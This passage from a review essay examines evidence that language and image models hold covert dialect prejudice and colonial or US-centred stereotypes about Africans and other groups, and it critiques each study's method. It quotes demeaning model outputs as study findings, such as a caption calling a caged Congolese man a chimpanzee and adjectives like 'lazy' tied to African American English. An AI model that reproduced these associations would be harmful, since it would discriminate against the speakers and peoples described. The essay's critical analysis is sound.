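Sociolinguists use the matched-guise technique to study prejudice about speech. People listen to recordings of the same message in two dialects and then describe the speakers. Since the content is the same, any difference in the descriptions reflects attitudes to the dialects. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted the technique to language models in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, replacing the recordings with tweets.

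They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, a dialect associated with the descendants of enslaved African Americans, and a translation of each into standard American English. One tweet says of bad dreams that "they be feelin too real", and its translation says that "they feel too real". The researchers inserted each version into sentences such as "A person who says [tweet] tends to be" and recorded the probability that the model gave to various adjectives as the next word. The prompts never mentioned race. An adjective's association with the dialect is then:

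association = the average, over all pairs, of log(p(adjective | dialect tweet) / p(adjective | translation))

Suppose "lazy" has a probability of 0.6% after a tweet in the dialect and 0.4% after its translation. The ratio is 1.5, and its natural logarithm is about 0.41. If a second pair shows no difference, its logarithm is 0 and the average score is about 0.20. A positive score means that the dialect makes the adjective more likely, although the model may still seldom produce it.

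Hofmann and colleagues tested twelve versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They also ran the experiment on unpaired tweets, because speakers of different dialects often discuss different things. The results were broadly similar.

*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), an earlier version of the study, describes several tests of whether the models were reacting to bad grammar rather than to the dialect. The researchers measured how much more strongly a model associated a text with the stereotypes of a 1933 survey than with other adjectives. For three of the models, the average was 0.097 for the dialect tweets and 0.048 for standard tweets with random errors added, so errors alone produced about half the effect. The researchers note that some of these errors, such as a missing "is", resemble features of the dialect.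 An error that does not occur in the dialect, "he am going", had no significant effect. In a separate test on short stories, Appalachian English evoked the stereotypes about half as strongly as African American English did, and Indian English did not evoke them significantly.

These controls are good evidence that linguistic form alone can change a model's associations, which the claim about genre prompts requires. But the experiments are only loosely analogous to genre prompting. Their prompts contained text in the dialect instead of just naming it, the models judged a speaker instead of writing about a place, and the researchers did not vary the requested genre.

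### Agreement with surveys from 1933 to 2012

In the Princeton Trilogy studies, psychologists surveyed American students about ethnic stereotypes in 1933, 1951 and 1969. A later team repeated the survey in 2012. Participants chose the five adjectives from a list of 84 that they thought best described a group. Hofmann and colleagues could use only 37 of the adjectives, because each had to be a single token in every model's vocabulary. This excluded "superstitious" and "happy-go-lucky", two of the most common choices for black Americans in 1933. "Happy-go-lucky" is close to the childlike image in colonial writing.

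For each model, the researchers ranked the 37 adjectives by their association with the dialect and checked how near the top each survey's top five adjectives appeared. If a survey's top two adjectives are first and fourth in a model's ranking, the score for that pair is (1/1 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.75. They calculated this score for the top adjective alone, the top two and so on up to five, then averaged the results. A perfect match scores 1, and a random ranking scores about 0.16.

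They also used prompts that name the group, such as "The black person is". They called the stereotypes measured this way overt and the associations with dialect covert. The scores in the table are averages across GPT-2, RoBERTa, Google's T5 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4 is missing because OpenAI did not provide enough of its probabilities.

| Survey | Top adjectives among the 37 | Covert agreement | Overt agreement |
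|---|---|---|---|
| 1933 | lazy, ignorant, musical, religious, stupid | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| 1951 | musical, lazy, ignorant, religious, stupid | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| 1969 | musical, lazy, sensitive, ignorant, religious | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 2012 | loud, loyal, musical, religious, aggressive | 0.21 | 0.25 |

Covert agreement was strongest with the 1933 survey in all four models and fell with each later survey. The overt trend is much less certain because it depends heavily on RoBERTa, which scored 0.41 for 2012. Without RoBERTa, the overt average for 2012 would be 0.19, lower than for 1969.

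The gap between the two kinds of stereotype was largest in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only models in the study post-trained on human feedback. When the prompt named black people, GPT-4's top adjectives were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". When it only quoted the dialect, they were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, GPT-4 convicted 49.8% of defendants who used the dialect and 35.3% of those who used standard English.

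### Why 1933 fits best

Any model that associates the dialect with bad qualities in general will match the 1933 list better than the 2012 list, because the 1933 list contains three insults while the 2012 list has only "loud" and "aggressive". The figures therefore do not show that the models absorbed the attitudes of the 1930s from text written in that decade.

Suppose a model ranked ten plainly negative adjectives from the list, in random order, above the other 27. Its expected agreement would be about 0.32 with the 1933 survey, 0.23 with 1951, 0.19 with 1969 and 0.22 with 2012. This ranking uses no information about any period, yet it reproduces most of the real models' agreement with the 1933 survey. The real models score about 0.05 higher on the first three surveys, so their associations are somewhat more specific than general hostility. For example, they tend to rank "ignorant" and "lazy"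 near the top, but not "cruel", which people rate as extremely negative.

Those stereotypes persisted after 1933, with "lazy" and "ignorant" still among the top adjectives in 1969. Later participants may have become less willing to choose such words without changing their minds, and Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge that researchers dispute what the improvement in the surveys means. People who would not choose "lazy" on a questionnaire can still write it anonymously online.

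Hofmann and colleagues attribute the prejudice to modern web text, not to old books. They point notably to "mock ebonics", writing that parodies African American speech. They did not search the training data, so this is also a hypothesis. Older sources are possible too, since white authors of the nineteenth century often used exaggerated dialect spelling for comic effect. But "finna" ("about to"), one of the features that evoked the 1933 stereotypes, is a rare spelling in older print, so its association with them probably comes from recent writing.

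The dialect study therefore provides little evidence that old text is responsible. Its results also concern African Americans, and adjectives such as "dirty" and "lazy" match nothing in the coding scheme for colonial framing. A model could have learned every stereotype in the 1933 survey and still not describe an African landscape as empty or timeless.

### Post-training and newer models

To test whether old associations survive post-training, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, scoring each model's top five adjectives from −2 (very unfavourable) to 2 (very favourable). The average for overt stereotypes rose from about −0.2 to 1.0. The average for covert stereotypes went from −1.1 to −1.0, which is not a significant change. They attribute the difference to developers knowing about overt racism and training against it, but not showing models examples that would teach them to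 treat the two dialects equally.

OpenAI had changed more than the feedback training between those two models. In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test by post-training Meta's Llama 3 8B with three methods and measuring its associations before and after. None of the methods changed the covert associations much, while the overt ones changed more easily. Unlike in the earlier study, the model linked the dialect with both very unfavourable and very favourable adjectives, and standard English with neutral ones. These results support the finding that post-training has little effect on covert associations, but not the idea that those associations are always negative.

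Other researchers have since found dialect prejudice in many models. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) reports that 16 of 19 models rated writers of African American English as less intelligent, and 18 rated them as more toxic. Most of the average differences were modest, but Llama 4 Maverick gave writers of the dialect a 22% probability of imprisonment and writers of standard English 0%. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) describes a similar pattern in German, with larger models from the same family generally more biased. Dialect prejudice therefore also affects groups that don't share the history of African Americans.

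Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, returned to the paired tweets and asked three models to rate them from 1 to 5 on twelve traits. When the models rated each tweet separately, the differences were mostly small to moderate. They were largest for traits closely related to language, such as articulation, and negligible for determination. Showing the models both versions together increased the bias, and in DeepSeek-V3 the average effect was 52% larger.

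Kondapally and colleagues also found that naming the dialect often made the bias worse, which they present as contradicting Hofmann and colleagues. But the experiments are not equivalent, because Hofmann and colleagues named a race without showing a tweet. Kondapally and colleagues kept the tweet and added a label, so their models received both cues at once. The label increased the bias mainly when the two versions of a tweet appeared together. When the tweets appeared separately, it slightly reduced the bias in two of the three models.

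This matters for genre prompts because a request for a travel piece about Ethiopia also combines two cues, the country's name and the genre. The name is explicit, so post-training may have taught the model to be careful with it, while the effect of the genre may have gone unnoticed. The dialect studies don't show which cue would prevail. The newer dialect experiments measure how strong the bias is but not which decade's stereotypes it resembles, so the match with 1933 has been shown only for models released by 2023. Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3, which Kondapally and colleagues tested in 2026, date from 2024 and are also well behind the strongest current models.

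Kondapally and colleagues tried to remove the bias by training Llama 3.1 to give both versions of a tweet the same scores. This reduced the difference for about half of the traits and increased it for others. So developers who know about a covert association can weaken it, but this method doesn't do so reliably.

### Captions for photographs of "human zoos"

From the 1870s to the 1930s, organisers in Europe and the United States exhibited colonised people to paying crowds in parks, zoos and world's fairs. Historians call these events human zoos. Many of the people on display had been kidnapped or coerced, and the organisers presented them as savages living in their natural surroundings.

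In *‘We can see a savage’*, Alenichev, Shaffer and colleagues (2025) tested how the image generator Midjourney described photographs of these exhibitions. Its "describe" function takes a picture and returns short text prompts for generating similar ones. The researchers found widely shared photographs through Google Images and Pinterest and submitted 134 of them in July 2024. Midjourney's filters rejected 34. Of the remaining 100, 60 showed people from Africa.

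The researchers generated 20 captions for each photograph, 2,000 in all, and counted five kinds of harm in them. They then generated more, up to 80 per photograph and 3,839 in total, and read them closely until no new themes appeared. In an online summary, Alenichev and colleagues give the percentages next to the figure of 3,800 captions, but in the paper these percentages are based on the first 2,000.

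| Harm | What counted | Captions | Rate | Closest part of the coding scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural erasure | Naming the wrong people, or calling a forced display a wedding | 1,090 | 54.5% | None |
| Essentialism | "Tribal", "traditional", or loincloths that nobody was wearing | 832 | 41.6% | Timelessness, in part |
| Othering | "Savages", "exotic", "cavemen" | 568 | 28.4% | Savagery, exoticism, timelessness |
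| Infantilisation | Adults as children, or captives as happily playing | 535 | 26.8% | Childlikeness |
| Dehumanisation | People as animals, objects or monsters | 221 | 11.1% | Savagery |

Of the captions, 202 fell into at least three categories. Midjourney described a Congolese man in a cage with a monkey as an "African American chimpanzee". It described a 1958 photograph of white Belgians feeding a Congolese girl over a fence as a scene of inclusivity. Alenichev and colleagues interpret the captions as evidence of a "colonial gaze", a demeaning view of colonised people from the colonisers' perspective.

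The rates are less informative than the examples. The whole team developed the coding scheme, but the first author did the coding, and the paper reports no measure of agreement between coders, though it acknowledges that othering and infantilisation are particularly subjective. The broadest category, cultural erasure, also includes ordinary mistakes, such as identifying North Africans as Indians or describing unfamiliar clothing as a T-shirt. A captioning program that was bad at identifying clothing would therefore score highly on it even if it had learned nothing from colonial writers.

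The study included no comparison photographs, so it is unclear how many of these errors are specific to colonised people. The 1893 world's fair in Chicago, for example, exhibited people from Dahomey, in present-day Benin, and also had Irish villages with costumed performers. If Midjourney called the Irish performers "traditional" and mistook their demonstrations for a wedding just as often, much of the essentialism and erasure would reflect how it describes people in costume. Comparing captions for the exhibition photographs with captions for ordinary portraits of people from Dahomey would separate the effect of the exhibition from the effect of who is pictured.

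### Where the colonial language came from

The experiment gave Midjourney colonial photographs, so some colonial language in its output is not surprising. Organisers had built the sets and chosen the costumes to make people look primitive. A program that only described the staging would repeat part of their message, even if it had not learned that message from old books. Genre prompts are different because a user who asks for a travel piece about Ethiopia provides no such material.

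Some of the words in Midjourney's captions may have come from the photographs themselves. Seventeen of the photographs included a legible original caption, which Midjourney tried to read. Alenichev and colleagues note remarkable similarities, including the word "savages", between the old and new captions for a 1901 photograph of people from Cape Lopez, in present-day Gabon. But they also say that the model seemed to respond to the original caption in this photograph, so the closest resemblance in the study is poor evidence of what Midjourney retained from training.

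The researchers chose famous photographs because these were probably in the model's training data. However, many of the web pages that show the photographs today are articles that condemn the exhibitions and quote the organisers' language. As with Conrad and Hegel, a model could have learned the words from critics. Alenichev and colleagues say they "can only speculate" about how the descriptions got from colonial writing into Midjourney's captions.

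Many of the captions also mix colonial imagery with modern ideas and language. Midjourney described Africans as playing basketball and called a Central African group African Americans. It identified Ludwig Heck, the director of the Berlin zoo, as the Confederate general Robert E. Lee. Other captions praised "cultural diversity" or depicted "racial harmony and integration", phrases that no exhibition guide of 1905 would have used.

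Some of that recent language may come from the genre of the captions. Many included phrases such as "in the style of" and codes for the shape of an image, which Midjourney users add to their prompts. Alenichev and colleagues infer that the program may have learned from such prompts. People who want a striking picture often ask for a "mysterious atmosphere", whatever the subject. That phrase and "exotic scene" are both among the paper's examples of othering. Every output in the experiment was this kind of caption, so we can't tell how much of the exoticism came from the genre and how much from the photographs.

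## Stories about African and other non-Western characters

Researchers have collected nearly 1.5 million machine-written stories to see how models portray people of different nationalities, races and social classes. Much of this evidence concerns the characters' roles and incomes, which the six-part coding scheme does not cover.

### Rescuers and the people they rescue

In *Laissez-Faire Harms*, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024) collected 500,000 stories of up to 100 words from five models available in 2023: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. They gave each model 100 prompts about everyday American life, 1,000 times each. None of the prompts mention race. Half of them describe people on their own or as equals, such as a doctor who works an overtime shift. The other half add someone who depends on the main character, as in "an American doctor who provides critical care for a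 patient in need".

The researchers estimated each character's race from the first name, mainly using Florida voter records in which people state their own race. Names typical of racial minorities appeared far more often in the dependent role. In the stories about work, for example, Jamal was the dependent character 154 times and the main character once.

Two raters also coded a sample of the stories for stereotypes. One code is the white saviour, a white character who wins admiration by rescuing someone of another race. In a story by Claude 2.0, a social worker named Sara finds food for Jamal's children and tells him, "Helping people is my calling". Another code is the noble savage, a figure portrayed in old European writing as uncivilised but admirable.

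The noble savage stereotype clearly has colonial origins, but Shieh and colleagues used it to code Inuit and Native American characters, not African ones. Of the 13 Inuit in the stories, 12 were sick patients. Native Americans had the main role in 19 stories and taught a traditional craft in 18 of them. In a GPT-4 story, one makes dreamcatchers with "sacred feathers" under an "ancient oak tree", which fits the exoticism and timelessness parts of the coding scheme.

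*Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Global Majority Nationalities* (Nguyen, Suresh et al., 2026) searched the same stories for nationalities. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 Mini to tell whether a word such as "Mexican" described the main character, the dependent one or something else, such as food. Among the stories with a dependent character, 9,050 included someone with a nationality other than American. The dependent character had such a nationality in 8,919 of these stories, and the main character did in 145. None of the main characters had an African nationality.

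The prompts explain much of this imbalance, because they all made the main character American. She could have a second nationality only through a detail such as an Italian grandmother. But the models could choose who needed help and where the story took place, so those choices are more informative.

To compare countries, Nguyen and colleagues counted how often each one's characters filled each of 150 roles. Kenya and Nigeria fell into a group with Guatemala, Haiti, Honduras, Nepal, Peru and Syria. In that group, 57.5% of the characters were patients of an American doctor. The researchers measured variety by entropy:

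H = −(the sum, over all roles, of p(role) × log₂ p(role))

The group's entropy was 2.90, equivalent to about 7.5 equally common roles (2^2.90 ≈ 7.5). A group that included France, Japan and Brazil had an entropy of 4.27, equivalent to about 19 equally common roles. Its characters were mostly friends or romantic partners.

The printed example for the group that includes Kenya and Nigeria is a story about Guatemala. An American cardiologist working in "a makeshift clinic" uses a device she brought from the United States to save a girl. This comes close to the scheme's "need for outside rule", which includes rescue that can only come from abroad. However, the prompt had asked for an American who saves a patient.

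### Changing the main character's country

Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether models favour whichever country the prompt names. They rewrote the 50 prompts with a dependent character for 195 countries, asking for "a star student from Iran", for instance, and had GPT-4.1 Nano write 30 stories for each combination. Only 172 of the 292,500 stories gave a character a different nationality from the one in the prompt, and that character was always in the dependent role. Of these, 21 were among the 1,500 stories with American main characters, compared with an average of 0.8 for each of the other countries. The model therefore rarely had a Kenyan doctor rescue foreigners, and it paired a capable main character with a needy foreigner far more often when the main character was American.

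Foreign characters in need of help were also much rarer than in the earlier stories, and the change of model probably explains part of the drop. For American main characters, the rate was 1.4% in the new stories, written by GPT-4.1 Nano, and 3.6% in the 250,000 comparable stories by older models. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the change of model had little to do with the drop, but they compare the 1.4% with a rate of 1.8% calculated from all 500,000 old stories, half of which came from prompts without a dependent character.

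One of the new stories is set in Ethiopia, the subject of GPT-3's essay in 2020. The prompt evidently asked for someone who tells a partner to do the chores. Alem asks Saba to "fetch water from the well", and she understands "the unspoken rhythm of their life". The story ends "beneath the vast African sky". Nobody needs rescuing, and nothing suggests that Ethiopians cannot govern themselves. The phrase about rhythm hints at timelessness and the one about the sky hints at exoticism, but a strict coder could decline to count either as a stereotype, since a couple can have a routine without living outside history.

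The researchers also looked for phrases that distinguished stories about 135 mostly developing countries from stories about other countries. They used TF-IDF, which scores a phrase highly if it is common in one collection and rare in others. "Bustling market", "mango tree" and "eyes sparkling" were typical of the first group, and "final exam" and "star student" of the second. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the first three phrases suggest "primitiveness", which seems too strong a word for "mango tree". The exam phrases are better evidence, because the school prompts were the same for both groups. Neither result is available for Africa alone.

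### Poverty, family and work

*Insidious by Design* is the study with the most detail about African characters, but it is small. The South African academics Sioux McKenna and Nompilo Tshuma collected 112 outputs, 96 of them stories, from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot between September 2025 and February 2026. They combined 12 names, including their own, with two story openings, and each chatbot completed each combination once. In one opening, the character "got out of bed and...". In the other, the character collects a matric certificate, the South African school-leaving qualification, and looks forward to telling the family.

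The researchers examined the characters' circumstances and noted which characters had plans and which had feelings. They report that characters with Black African names typically lived in townships or on the edges of cities, had money problems and drew strength from their families' sacrifices. The fathers of the young Black men were often dead or missing. Characters with Afrikaans names moved easily through universities and professions. The study gives no counts for any of these patterns.

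The paper's main example contrasts two stories by ChatGPT. Mthokozisi Sithole straightens his sheets "as his grandmother had taught him" and carries a notebook of goals that "sometimes felt impossibly big". Schalk plans when to register at university and "join the engineering society". But the two stories appear to come from different prompts. Mthokozisi has just got out of bed, whereas Schalk's plan begins with a family celebration, so he has presumably just collected his certificate. A story that starts there is likely to include university plans whatever the character's name. A contrast between two stories by Grok has the same problem. The pattern may still be real, since the researchers read all 96 stories, but these examples do not isolate the effect of the name.

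*StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) tested poverty and occupation on a far larger scale. In the study, 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, wrote about 650,000 stories in ten languages. Each prompt gave the main character one attribute, such as a low income or an origin in sub-Saharan Africa, and one of 36 situations, such as playing chess or going to hospital. Three models, two of which had also written some of the stories, then read each story and recorded the character's other attributes.

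Le Jeune and colleagues measured how strongly two attributes went together by their lift, the same ratio of actual to expected frequency used to identify collocates. If 5% of all characters work in farming but 12% of those from sub-Saharan Africa do, the lift is 12/5 = 2.4. The researchers kept pairs that had a lift of at least 2 and were statistically significant. They asked 247 people in the United Kingdom to rate from 1 to 5 how much each pair reinforced a harmful stereotype.

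| Association | Models | Average harm rating |
|---|---|---|
| A character from sub-Saharan Africa works in farming | 2 of 23 | 3.75 |
| A character with a low income comes from sub-Saharan Africa | 3 of 23 | 3.71 |
| A character from sub-Saharan Africa works in science or engineering | 6 of 23 | 1.57 |

More models linked sub-Saharan Africans with science and engineering than with farming. By contrast, all 23 models gave poor characters little education, and 12 made financial professionals Jewish. The link with farming may partly reflect the fact that roughly half of workers in sub-Saharan Africa are in agriculture.

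These results do not show how often such associations would appear in ordinary fiction. The prompt told models to reveal "many details about the character's socio-economic background" and suggested education, employment and housing, which a short story could easily leave out. The study also recorded characters' attributes but not how the prose described them, so it would miss a story that portrayed an African village as timeless but gave its main character an ordinary job.

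### Colonial and present-day framings

The table applies the coding scheme to phrases from the stories and suggests where a model could have learned each idea.

| Phrase | Part of the scheme | Plausible sources |
|---|---|---|
| "sacred feathers" | Exoticism | Old tales of noble savages, modern craft shops |
| "a makeshift clinic in rural Guatemala" | Need for outside rule, in part | Missionary memoirs, modern medical charities |
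| "the vast African sky" | Exoticism, weakly | Explorers' journals, safari brochures |
| "insurance was a foreign concept to many" (in Kabul) | Timelessness, in part | Colonial accounts of backwardness, modern business reports |
| Goals that "sometimes felt impossibly big" | None | Modern memoirs, journalism and charity appeals |

Every phrase that fits the scheme could have come from recent writing as easily as from colonial writing. Mthokozisi's story doesn't fit the scheme at all. His hardship may be a stereotype, but he is neither childlike nor exotic, and no foreigner comes to help him.

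Some details in the stories can be linked to a particular period. McKenna and Tshuma describe townships as a product of apartheid, which began in 1948, so a model is very unlikely to have learned about them from books now in the American public domain, which were published before 1931. South Africans have also written about townships and family sacrifice in their own novels and autobiographies. A model that repeats these themes is not necessarily repeating an outsider's view, although it may apply them to too many characters.

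The roles of other nationalities also suggest modern sources. In one group of countries (Afghanistan, Iraq, the Philippines and Vietnam), half of the characters were patients of an American nurse. One of these stories takes place in "a battleground". American forces fought major wars in three of the four countries after 1960, so Victorian books could not have described these wars. In another group, which included India and Pakistan, 59.3% of the characters were new employees mentored by an American software developer.

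A story with modern details can still follow an older plot. An American doctor who saves a grateful villager with a portable heart scanner plays much the same part as a missionary doctor in a nineteenth-century memoir. Writers have retold that plot ever since, so a model could have learned it from texts of any period since then.

### One plot for 236 countries

The strongest evidence against a colonial source comes from *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, by Rettberg and Wigers (2025). In January 2025, they had GPT-4o-mini write 11,800 stories, 50 for each of 236 countries and territories. The prompt was "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story", with the nationality changed for each country or territory. They added "potential" because without it the model tended to summarise existing novels. Unlike the prompts about doctors and patients, this one left the plot open.

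GPT-4o-mini used much the same plot for nearly every country. The main character lives in or returns to a small town or village where people have lost touch with their traditions or a developer threatens the old buildings. The main character organises a festival or other community event, and the place revives. In one story set in Ghana, the young people are "absorbed in smartphones and the lure of the city" until the main character teaches everyone the traditional dances.

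The nostalgia and attachment to tradition in the Ghanaian story clearly belong to the model's usual way of telling a story. The Norwegian stories are about villages too, often with forest spirits who warn of an imbalance between people and nature, and 20 of the 50 are titled "The Whispering Pines". In the American stories, someone comes home from the city to save a small town, and 23 of the titles begin with "The Last Train". Read alone, the Ghanaian story might seem to present Africa as a land of villages and ancient customs, but the comparison with Norway could separate a vivid genre from a colonial view of Africa.

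The plot also doesn't fit some parts of the coding scheme. The Ghanaian villagers solve their own problem, so they do not need outside rule. Their young people have smartphones and want to leave, so the village is not timeless, even though the story presents the change as a loss.

Rettberg and Wigers found some differences between countries. The American stories have no supernatural events, and they have small towns where many others have villages. Malawi's stories use the word "village" most, but only slightly more than the second-place country's. The researchers think the model writes about most countries as an outsider would, adding to the plot whatever foreigners associate with each place. It does the same for Norway, so an outsider's view need not be a colonial one.

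The evidence about Africa is weaker than the size of the dataset suggests. The researchers closely read the stories for Norway, the United States, Israel and Palestine, but only sampled those for many other countries. They did not count how many African stories follow the common plot. Stories with the same plot can also describe their characters unequally. For example, a plot summary would not show whether Ghanaian elders spoke in proverbs while Norwegian elders discussed planning permission.

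### The researchers' explanations

Nguyen and colleagues attribute their results to a view of the world centred on the United States and compare it with Said's account of Orientalism. The concentration of needy foreigners in stories with American main characters supports the idea of a US-centred view, but it does not show whether that view is a century old or comes from recent news, films and charity appeals. The researchers also tested only models from American companies, so they could not check whether models developed elsewhere produce the same pattern.

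McKenna and Tshuma blame training data dominated by English-language writing from richer countries, and see the stories as continuing colonial ways of thinking. To explain the missing fathers, they point to a 1955 South African government commission, a 1965 American government report and later writing about development. These are plausible sources for a stereotype about black families, but the researchers did not search any training data for them.

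One of their observations suggests that context strongly influences these portrayals. Given only the name Sioux McKenna, ChatGPT wrote about a woman in a New York apartment overlooking Central Park. When McKenna tried the same prompt while logged in to her own account, the character became a higher education researcher in the South African town of Makhanda who drinks rooibos tea. The first story was therefore a default that further information could override. The account may have supplied that information, so the example does not show what the model had learned in training.

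Rettberg and Wigers propose several causes for the common plot. The American stories resemble the sentimental television films of the American brand Hallmark. A *New York Times* analysis of 424 of these films found that 40% had a heroine who returned to her home town. GPT-4o-mini may have learned the pattern from plot summaries or self-published romances. Developers may also have removed conflict by filtering the training data or by discouraging violent content in post-training. The researchers acknowledge that their own prompt could also be responsible.

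Their account of post-training describes OpenAI's o-series of reasoning models, which does not include GPT-4o-mini, so it is unreliable on that point. The general idea is still plausible, and researchers could test it by comparing stories an open model writes before and after post-training. If post-training caused the uniformity, the earlier stories should be more varied. If the same plot is already common in them, the uniformity more likely came from pretraining.

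Le Jeune and colleagues suspect that models from different companies produce the same stereotypes because they share pretraining data and undergo similar post-training. A quarter of the harmful associations appeared in at least half of the models. The associations also varied with the prompt's language, and models typically produced about half of theirs in only one or two of the ten languages. This suggests that models draw on stereotypes found in writing in each language, but it does not show how old that writing is. None of the ten languages was from sub-Saharan Africa. The researchers do not claim to know what caused any particular association.

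All the chatbots in these studies had been through post-training, so some stereotypes about nationality and class survive it. The studies do not establish that these stereotypes came from colonial-era text.

### No comparison outside fiction

None of the five studies included prompts for the same content outside a story, so they don't measure the effect of the literary genre. A model might be just as likely to make a Kenyan the patient in a nurse training exercise or a sample hospital report as in a story.

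*Insidious by Design* is the only one of these studies that collected nonfiction answers as well as stories. Its 16 nonfiction outputs answer four questions about development, such as "What do developing countries need?" They left out nearly all African thinkers on the subject, and Copilot described the economies of the underdeveloped world as "weak, often agriculture-based". These answers show that a narrow view of Africa can appear outside fiction, but not whether fiction makes it worse, because a question about economic policy and a story about a young man getting out of bed differ in far more than genre.

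In a separate test, Le Jeune and colleagues kept the subject constant and varied the instructions. They compared three prompts that all asked for a story: their usual prompt, one that encouraged diverse and inclusive characters, and one that forbade stereotypes. Only the prompt that forbade stereotypes reduced the number of harmful associations.

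## Travel descriptions and explanations of places

A factual description of a place leaves out most of what is true about it, so researchers can learn something about a model from the facts it includes. They can also compare the facts it includes for African and European places.

### Descriptions of fifty cities

In *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models*, Qadri, Davani and colleagues at Google (2025) studied two ways a culture can disappear from a model's answers. The first is omission, where the model never mentions the place, and the second is simplification, where it mentions the place but presents only one side of it. They used a different task to study each.

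To study simplification, researchers had Google's PaLM describe 50 cities, 11 of them African. They used five prompts for each city, such as "Tell me about" followed by the city's name, and collected ten answers to each prompt, for a total of 2,500 descriptions. Eleven contractors in India marked the themes in the descriptions. Three of them read each description, and a theme counted if at least two marked it. The themes included culture (such as art, museums and languages), economy (such as business, growth and poverty), history, geography and social issues.

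Only two of the ten cities whose descriptions mentioned culture most were in Africa or Asia, compared with nine of the ten whose descriptions mentioned it least. The pattern reversed for the economy, where seven of the top ten cities were African or Asian. Descriptions of African cities mentioned culture 21.4% of the time and the economy 20.0%.

Qadri and colleagues see this as an old Western habit of treating the global north as the home of civilisation and the south as a place to develop. They also mention early twentieth-century colonists and missionaries, whose stories of African primitiveness helped justify colonial rule.

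The economic theme is weak evidence for that history because it combines poverty with commerce. One of the printed examples describes Nigeria's largest city as the country's "commercial nerve center", which is nearly the opposite of timelessness. The cultural theme is better evidence. One of the five prompts was for "a few paragraphs about the culture" of the city, so PaLM could have scored 20% by mentioning culture only in response to that prompt. A score of 21.4% means that it either left culture out of many of those responses or almost never mentioned African culture in response to the other four prompts.

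PaLM's printed description of Addis Ababa covers the highlands, the rainy season and the Great Rift Valley, and calls the landscape "very beautiful!" It is unlike GPT-3's essay about what ails Ethiopia, as the claim about genre prompts predicts for a plain question. But PaLM was also a different model, and the researchers had put instructions against stereotypes in its prompt, so either could explain the difference. The description of Mogadishu is about a civil war between al-Shabaab and the Transitional Federal Government, which existed from 2004 to 2012, so PaLM must have learned about that government from recent text.

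### Travel recommendations

To study omission, Qadri and colleagues asked PaLM 2, a later model, questions such as "I like art. Which city should I visit?" They tried seven interests and four ways of setting up the assistant, and collected 280 answers. Southern European cities appeared in 48.9% of the answers and Western European ones in 41.1%. Cape Town, the only Southern African city named, appeared in 4.3%, and Northern African cities in 2.9%. No answer named a city in Central, Eastern or Western Africa. African cities came up only for particular interests, such as "authentic places".

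Linking Africa with authenticity and Paris with art fits the exoticism part of the coding scheme. The omission is harder to attribute to colonial framing, because Australia and New Zealand also reached only 2.9%. A traveller who asks for one city will usually be given a famous one. Mellors's *ChatGPT and the tourist trail* found the same preference for iconic landmarks in 50 conversations with ChatGPT. Omission also differs from emptiness, which the coding scheme applies to places that a text describes.

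Bhagat, Vasisht and Pruthi (2024), in *Richer Output for Richer Countries*, came closer to varying the genre while holding the place constant. They asked five models for both travel recommendations and stories about towns and villages in 190 countries, collecting about 300,000 answers in all. For each genre, they measured how distinctive a place's answers were by averaging the rarity of the words in them. A word's rarity is the total number of answers divided by the number that contain it, so among 1,000 answers, a word found in 500 scores 2 and a word found in 5 scores 200.

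Travel recommendations for sub-Saharan Africa scored 37% to 43% lower than those for North America, depending on the model. Scores correlated more strongly with how often a country appears in the Pile, an open training set (0.45 to 0.53), than with national income per person (0.27 to 0.39). The generic travel text may therefore come from a shortage of writing about these places, regardless of how old the existing writing is.

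Hardship in the stories followed a different pattern. It appeared in 47% of stories about sub-Saharan Africa and 20% of those about North America, and it was much more closely related to national income than to mentions in the Pile. In GPT-4's stories, it was most common for Somalia, Niger, South Sudan and Afghanistan. A model could not have learned from colonial-era books which countries would be poorest in the 2020s, and South Sudan became independent only in 2011.

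Bhagat and colleagues measured hardship only in the stories and calculated distinctiveness separately for each genre, so their results don't show whether a travel request changes how a model portrays a place.

Two of their printed examples, both answers to questions about an ordinary day, allow a small comparison between places. Both open at sunrise. The one about a Lebanese town ends in a place where "tradition meets beauty", and the one about Marino, in Italy, calls life there "a beautiful blend of tradition and simplicity". Much of the nostalgia evidently comes with this kind of description. The clearest difference is that the Lebanese men work in the fields while the women cook and do chores, whereas the Italian description does not divide tasks between men and women.

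### An article about a safari lodge

Nobody appears to have published a systematic study of the travel articles that language models write about Africa. The most direct evidence is *Artificial Intelligence and travel writing*, a column in the newspaper Nation by the Kenyan travel writer John Fox. Fox asked ChatGPT for a 650-word article about a stay at Kilaguni Lodge in Tsavo West National Park. ChatGPT's article began "Nestled deep within the heart of Tsavo West" and included the phrase "the untamed beauty of Africa's wild landscapes".

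Fox called this "PR speak" and guessed that ChatGPT had learned from travel agencies. He complained that the article named few specific places and left out, for example, the Shetani lava flows, where villagers once believed the devil had appeared. A coder could mark the opening paragraph as exotic, and perhaps as empty, since it mentions wildlife and travellers but no Kenyans. But a national park is supposed to be wild, and "sumptuous accommodations" doesn't sound like a Victorian explorer.

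Fox then asked ChatGPT for 650 words on what two Nairobi galleries had contributed to Kenyan art. This time it named exhibitions and artists and described the galleries as "positioning Kenyan art on the global stage". The same model could therefore write about Kenya without wilderness imagery. Fox had changed both the subject and the kind of article, so the comparison does not show which change mattered.

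An experiment by Carvalho, Loureiro and colleagues (2025) gives some support to his guess about travel agencies. They showed 455 people in the United Kingdom promotional tourism texts written by humans, by ChatGPT and by the two together. The participants could not tell the three apart, so ChatGPT can evidently write convincing modern advertising.

### What local people consider important

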